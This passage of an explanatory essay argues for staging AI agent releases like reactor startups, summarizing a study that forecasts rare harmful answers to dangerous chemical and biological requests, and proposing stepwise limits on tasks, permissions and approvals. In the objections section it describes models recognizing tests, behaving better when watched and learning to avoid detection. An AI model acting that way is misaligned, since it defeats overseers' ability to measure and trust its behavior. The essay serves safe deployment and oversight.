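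Few companies would expand that slowly, and they wouldn't need to for refunds. If each refund is limited to $50, ten mistakes cost at most $500. But if a single mistake could disable a hospital's computers, even 3 million tasks without a mistake would be weak reassurance. The company would have to limit the agent's permissions so that it could not make that mistake.

### Forecasting failures before they happen

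A count of clean tasks leaves out near misses. A model that refuses a dangerous request once might still comply once in 10,000 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used these small probabilities to forecast what would happen with many more requests.

Jones and colleagues measured the chance that each request would produce the unwanted behavior. Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest chance, and a larger set of requests is likely to include some with an even higher chance. They found that the negative logarithm of the highest chance in a set tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

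In an invented example, the worst of 100 requests produces a harmful answer once in 10⁶ attempts, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in requests, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 requests (one harmful answer in about 460 attempts) and 1.8 for 100,000 (one in about 60). A developer could anticipate this danger even if no request in the small test had produced a harmful answer on its first attempt.

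To forecast, the researchers take the ten requests with the highest probabilities and convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). They fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Then they extend the line to rarer requests.

The main experiments used an AI model to write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how likely the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000 was to get a harmful answer. To save computing, they mostly measured the chance of one particular harmful answer instead of every possible one.

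The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed badly. The method underestimated the true value in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer mentioning a key term, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

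By comparison, engineers typically expect the measured worth of a control rod group to be within 15 percent of the prediction. But even a rough forecast can justify a hold. If the forecast probability for the worst request is 1 in 100, a developer has reason to stop even if the true value is 1 in 1,000. A forecast that is too low is more dangerous because it could encourage the developer to continue.

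The forecasts of the worst request covered increases of at most 900 times in the number of requests. The forecasts of the chance that at least one request would produce the harmful answer covered increases of up to 5,000 times. A widely used model may receive billions of requests a day. Jones and colleagues also drew the small and large sets from the same source, so their method does not account for attackers who change their requests when the first ones fail.

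### Objections to staging AI releases

Unlike a reactor's steam dryer, an AI model can sometimes recognize that it is being tested. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, no number of passed tests will give a reliable bound on its behavior in real use.

Staged release partly answers this objection because its evidence comes from real tasks. The developer can also pick tasks for review at random after the agent has finished, so the agent has no sign beforehand of which ones will be reviewed. But each release step gives the model something new, such as more permissions, and it might behave differently as a result. METR also warned that future models might show fewer faults because they have learned to avoid detection, and that outsiders could not rule this out without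 deep access to the developer's systems.

Another objection is that abilities can appear suddenly, so a small step can greatly change the risk. This problem is most serious when a developer trains a new model. A released model that receives no further training should change less, though a new tool or a clever user may reveal an ability nobody had noticed.

Anthropic's data suggest that such unused ability is common. The longest Claude Code turns lengthened smoothly across several model releases instead of jumping with each one, and the company concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. A sudden change may therefore come when a limit is loosened as well as when a new model is released. It is sensible to return to a lower step for a new model, as for a new reactor core, and to hold again after adding any powerful tool.

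Copied weights are harder to control. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model. OpenAI could pause its own workloads in 2026, but a developer cannot shut down copies on other people's machines. Whoever runs the copies also decides what permissions the agents have, how many there are, and whether anyone approves their actions.

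Staging therefore works only while the developer controls the weights. Publishing them effectively raises every limit at once, and the developer can't lower the limits again. A developer could first run the model on its own servers and publish the weights only if it would accept the results of unrestricted use. It would also need strong security from the start, because theft of the weights has the same effect as publishing them.

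Finally, AI developers have no accepted theory for calculating how a model will behave. Reactor engineers can predict the critical boron concentration before startup and investigate if the measurement is too far from the prediction. Jones and colleagues can extrapolate a pattern in their data, but they cannot be sure how far it will hold.

Nuclear engineers also sometimes work without a complete theory. The inverse count plot relies on measurements alone, and its early projections are poor, but operators can use it safely because they move the rods only a little at a time. AI developers could do the same with failure rates by writing down a forecast before each step. If they forecast 2 failures and saw 40, they would have reason to stop even if all 40 were minor, because they had misunderstood the system. The lack of theory is a reason to take smaller steps, but it also means that nobody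 can say how small the steps need to be.

### Raising several limits together

None of the six candidates has all five properties, but some compensate for each other's weaknesses. Permissions limit the harm from one failure, and the number of tasks limits how many failures can occur. Engineers at boiling water reactors already define test plateaus by two quantities, power and water flow.

The refund company could define its steps like this:

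| Step | Tasks | Largest refund | Refunds a person must approve | Loss at 1 mistake in 1,000 if nobody catches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | $50 | All | $150 |
| 2 | 10,000 | $50 | All | $500 |
| 3 | 10,000 | $500 | All | $5,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | $500 | Those above $100 | $5,000 |

The last column is the number of tasks times the mistake rate times the largest refund. It stays the same between steps 3 and 4, but the loss becomes more likely because people check fewer refunds. Each step changes only one limit, so if mistakes increase, the company knows where to look first. The company also has to measure the mistake rate again at each step, since larger refunds may attract more fraud.

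This approach becomes slow with many quantities. Raising six quantities from the first of four levels to the fourth, one level at a time, takes 18 steps, or 36 weeks at two weeks per step. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on November 18, according to Infobae, so a company that needed 36 weeks would still be testing the first model long after its replacement arrived.

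A practical plan would raise perhaps three quantities: permissions, the number of tasks and the share of actions that need no approval. Nine one-week steps would take a little over two months. The developer could keep the limits on running time and the number of agents fixed. It could use training compute to decide when to pause a training run.

Someone also has to enforce the limits. A developer can do this for an agent it runs itself. But many businesses build their own agents on a developer's model, and the developer may not know whether a person reviews the results. For those agents, the business would have to count the tasks and approvals, and an outside body would have to check its records.
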